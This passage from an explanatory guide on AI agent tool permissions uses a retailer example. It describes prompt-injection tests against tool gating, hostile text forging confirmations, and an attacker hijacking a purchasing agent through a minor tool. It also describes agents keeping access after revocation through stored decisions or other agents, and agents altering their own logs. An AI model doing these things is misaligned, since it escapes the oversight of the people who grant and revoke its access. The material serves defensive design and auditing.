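An agent can also reduce the access it needs by looking for a less demanding plan. Zhou and Zhang propose that it compare the plans that would do the job well enough, choose one that fits its existing grant, and ask for more access only if none does. For example, if a customer has forgotten an order number, the agent could ask for the date of purchase before anyone considers letting it search the database.

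The agent may need some access just to discover which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest approving limited exploration first and any further access separately. They did not test these proposals.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, did test a related idea, which is to hide a risky tool until the agent needs it and has permission to use it. An agent that is summarising an email never sees the tool for sending one. If the task is to send a reply, the tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, works like this:

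1. Someone lists what each tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which facts must be confirmed before its use.
2. The software finds a route from the current situation to the goal, with a penalty for risky tools.
3. It shows the agent only the next tool on that route.
4. If that tool is risky and a required fact is unconfirmed, the software shows a tool that can confirm the fact instead. If there is none, it stops and asks for help.

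Iyer and Babu built 80 tasks with a tempting but unauthorised tool and attacked each with three versions of a prompt injection. When the software showed whichever tool came next without checking for permission, 25% of attacks led to a risky call, compared with none when it checked. Seven models gave exactly these results and completed all the tasks that required a risky action.

Such uniform figures reflect the software more than the models. A quarter of the tasks contained a dangerous shortcut, and where possible the researchers forced the model to choose one of the tools it could see. An agent can't call a tool that the software withholds, so the 0% follows from the design.

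Iyer and Babu found that the method fails if hostile text can forge a confirmation. For refunds, the retailer's order system, not the customer's email, should confirm that the order exists and hasn't already been refunded. The method also doesn't prevent the agent from misusing a tool once it can see that tool.

### Reviewing a grant

The cyber agencies describe a hypothetical company that checks its purchasing agent's permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually start relying on the purchasing agent. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, and uses that access to change contracts and approve payments. The company's logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

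To avoid this, the retailer should log each grant when it makes it. The entry should include the grades and their evidence, the reason for the verdict, the limits, the expiry date and the person responsible. It should also name the tool's version, the agent's model and the other tools the agent holds, because a change in any of these is a reason to look again:

- **A new version of the tool.** The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions that somebody regularly verifies.
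- **A new model.** In Yang and colleagues' test, the rate of needlessly powerful choices ranged from below 10% to 64.9% with identical tools, so a change of model can matter as much as a change of tool.
- **A new combination.** The retailer should apply its combination rule again whenever the agent gains a tool.

Strange behaviour is a fourth trigger, and the agencies recommend that software automatically restrict the agent's permissions when it occurs. They also say agents should not be able to alter their own logs.

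Regular reviews catch what these triggers miss, such as a permission that nobody uses any more. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends a review every quarter. It also describes a setting that blocks nothing but records what a new rule would have blocked. This helps tighten an existing grant without stopping legitimate work, but it is unsuitable for introducing a dangerous tool, because the agent can do anything with the tool while the setting is on.

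None of this government advice is law. NIST has also proposed sets of security controls for single agents and for systems of several agents.

### Taking a grant back

Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of revoking a grant depends on how far an action has got. If the retailer revokes the refund tool at noon, the agent can't start any more refunds, but the payment company may still complete the ones it has already received. Revoking access to customer records doesn't delete the copies in the agent's notes, and revoking access to email can't recall messages the agent has already sent.

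The agent may even keep its access after the retailer revokes the grant. In another of the cyber agencies' invented cases, a support agent keeps using permission decisions it stored at startup. The agent might also be able to reach the same tool through another agent. The retailer should practise revoking the grant on a test account and check that the next call fails.

### Checking that reviewers agree

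When two reviewers grade the same requests as a test of consistency, raw agreement can mislead. Two reviewers who each approved 90% of requests at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

For the random reviewers, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 82%, so kappa is 0. Parkinson and colleagues also found 82% agreement when a person checked the access types that a language model had assigned to 150 tools, but chance agreement was only about 40%, so kappa was 0.70.

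The pattern of disagreements can be more useful than their number. In 20 of the 27, the model chose "write" and the person chose the more serious "administer". A retailer that found such a pattern should rewrite the definition of that grade, since both reviewers were probably consistent but interpreted it differently.

### Test requests with known answers

To check accuracy as well as agreement, the retailer needs requests whose correct answer it already knows. It could occasionally add a request to refund a card the customer never used, or to send a reply that mentions someone else's order. These requests should go to a test account, so that approving them does no harm. Anthropic's study of paid testers worked in much the same way. The cyber agencies recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval.

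A clean record proves less than it seems to. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of bad requests, the chance of catching all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests without a miss | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger numbers of tests, 3/*n* is close enough. Ten tests provide very little evidence, because a reviewer who misses 11% of bad requests would still pass all ten about 31% of the time. After 60 tests without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, and one miss in those 60 would raise that limit to nearly 8%.

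Whether a 5% miss rate is good enough depends on how common bad requests are. If one refund request in a hundred is fraudulent and the reviewer misses 5% of those, one request in 2,000 will be a fraud that gets through. The retailer can compare the resulting losses with its cap.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real attacks and that the reviewer can't recognise them. Some tests should be legitimate requests that look odd, to catch a reviewer who refuses too much. Staff should know that tests happen, but not which requests are tests.

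An automated reviewer can take 300 tests in an afternoon, though 300 versions of the same trick count for much less than 300 different tricks. People are slower to test, and at five tests a month the retailer needs a year to give one employee 60. By then, fraudsters' faked photographs may look quite different from those in the first tests.
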